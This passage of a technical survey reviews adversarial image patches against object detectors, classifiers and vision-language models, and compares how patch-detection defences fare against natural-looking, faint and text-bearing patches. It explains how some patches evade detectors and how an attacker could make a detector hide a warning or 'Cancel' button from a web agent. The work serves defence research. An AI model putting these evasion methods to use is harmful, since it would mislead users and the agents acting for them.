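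The gripper picture did more harm than the optimised patch, but the defence worked much better against it, so recognisable content is not always harder to suppress. But Horiba and colleagues had trained a separate probe on that picture, and it raised false alarms in 9.45% of clean frames, compared with 1.47% for the original probe in the same test. The robot's own gripper may have caused some of these false alarms. The original probe flagged every square of random noise but few plain black or white ones, which suggests it mainly responds to texture. Horiba and colleagues did not report whether this probe could detect the gripper picture, and they did not test an attacker who tried to evade it.

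### Patches that look natural

Sharp colour changes and high entropy are signs of optimised texture, but a patch that looks like an ordinary picture may have neither. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) uses a diffusion model to generate such patches, which are meant to fool object detectors without attracting people's attention. An earlier method, GNAP, used a different kind of image generator.

Zheng and colleagues included both in a comparison of 11 defences against patches meant to stop a detector from finding people. The table shows average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how reliably the detector finds people. The last column shows how well the region marked by NAPGuard, a network trained to find patches, overlaps the real patch. PAD also marks patches, using a large general-purpose segmentation model.

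| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | DIFFender | NAPGuard's overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 51.6 | 65% |
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 73.6 | 47.6 | 77% |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 67.5 | 11% |
| Diffusion (natural-looking) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 72.1 | 35% |

The defences improved the scores much less against the natural-looking patches, and DIFFender lowered the detector's score against GNAP. But these patches did less damage to begin with, so there was less to repair, and the defended detectors mostly scored higher against them than against the ordinary patches. The overlap is better evidence that natural-looking patches are hard to find, because it does not depend on how much damage they do. SAC's overlap was 21% for each of the two ordinary patches and about 1% or less for the natural-looking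 ones.

Zheng and colleagues found similar amounts of fine detail in both kinds of patch, so fine detail does not seem to explain the difference. They argue that detectors fail because their training included too few patches of this sort. When they retrained NAPGuard on a more varied collection, its score against the diffusion patches rose from 71.4 to 85.7.

Faint patches are even harder to detect. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, place a patch where the picture has a lot of texture and change the brightness of its pixels while keeping their basic colour. The patches covered 14% of the picture and were meant to make ResNet-50 answer "toaster". The table shows how often they still succeeded after each defence, none of which the attacker had prepared for.

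| Patch | SAC | Jedi | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 2.7% | 46.8% | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| Patch limited to changes of 16/255 | 11.6% | 68.2% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| Dutta and Zhang's faint patch | 100% | 78.6% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

When 28 people compared clean and attacked pictures, they correctly identified the patches limited to 16/255 in 94.5% of cases, but DIFFender and DiffPAD stopped very few of those patches. People identified the faint patches in only 4.2% of cases.

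### Where patches with words fit in

Moving patches that contain words are easy to see and may not look natural. Nothing in Bailey and colleagues' program discouraged sharp colour changes, so the letters probably appear among a lot of optimised texture. A detector might find that texture easily even though a person can read the word. This is a guess, because none of the detector studies here tested such patches.

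An attacker could try to remove the texture with a smoothness penalty or an image generator, as Casper and colleagues did when attacking classifiers. Nobody has shown how large such a patch would have to be to make a model output a chosen sentence.

DIFFender helped much less against realistic stickers, which rely on plain visible content, than against Brown and colleagues' patch. With the stickers, it raised accuracy from 39.8% to 53.5% for the classifier Inception v3 and from 51.6% to 70.3% for Swin-S. Wei and colleagues suggest that their method can also detect a meaningful sticker if it is out of place, as a stop sign on a table may be. That suggestion does not cover an advertisement on a web page, which is not out of place.

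Ordinary text and logos can mislead models without any optimised texture for a detector to find. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a search for words and graphics that do this. Warning the model about such words and graphics in the prompt made the attacks less successful but did not stop them, especially when the graphics used contained no text. Suppressing the parts of CLIP that respond to writing, as *Dyslexify* does, could make it harder for a model to read a sign the user has asked about.

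Two other approaches use a vision-language model. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) gives the model examples of known patches and prompts it to determine whether a new picture contains one. Its main tests use Brown and colleagues' patch and a patch designed for vision transformers. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares a picture with many general text prompts and checks whether the pattern of matches is unusual. It also tests attackers who know about the detector. This kind of check does not require the patch to have an odd texture, but a photograph dominated by an ordinary billboard could also give an unusual pattern.

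### False alarms on signs and advertisements

A detector can look accurate in tests where half the pictures contain patches and still raise too many false alarms for everyday use. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) reports that a small network, trained on a few hundred pairs of pictures, could tell patched pictures from clean ones with 90% accuracy. If one screenshot in 10,000 had a malicious patch, a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of clean screenshots would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real patch.

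Web pages would probably produce more false alarms than ordinary photographs because advertisements are meant to stand out. They have bold letters and sharp edges, and their subject is often unrelated to the rest of the page. None of these studies reports a false-alarm rate for ordinary advertisements, logos or road signs. A useful test would mix moving patches with real advertisements of the same size, including some with words such as "download".

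In other settings, false alarms have caused detectors to miss people. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with a real camera, PAD sometimes wrongly identified people as patches and removed them, so the detector missed them. When Wei and colleagues used the original DIFFender on infrared pictures with no patch, the detector missed 42.2% of the people it had previously found. Adapting DIFFender to infrared reduced this to 7.0%.

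### Removing half the picture

Zheng and colleagues found that larger patches were easier to locate, but that the defended detectors performed worse against them. Locating a large patch does not restore what it covers. This hardly matters when the patch covers 5% of the picture. Inception v3 was right 84.0% of the time when DIFFender only blanked the patch, and 88.3% when it repainted the area.

If Bailey and colleagues' 160-pixel moving patch lands in the middle of a 224-pixel picture, removing it leaves only a border 32 pixels wide. A diffusion model can fill the gap with something plausible, but it cannot recover a face, a price or a line of text that the patch covered. A user who asks about the picture could then get a confident description of details that were not in the original.

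An advertisement on a web page has its own space and might not cover anything the user needs, so the browser could hide it without repainting anything if the detector marked the right area. If the detector marks a warning or a "Cancel" button instead, the agent will act without seeing it. An attacker who learns what triggers the detector could cause this error deliberately.
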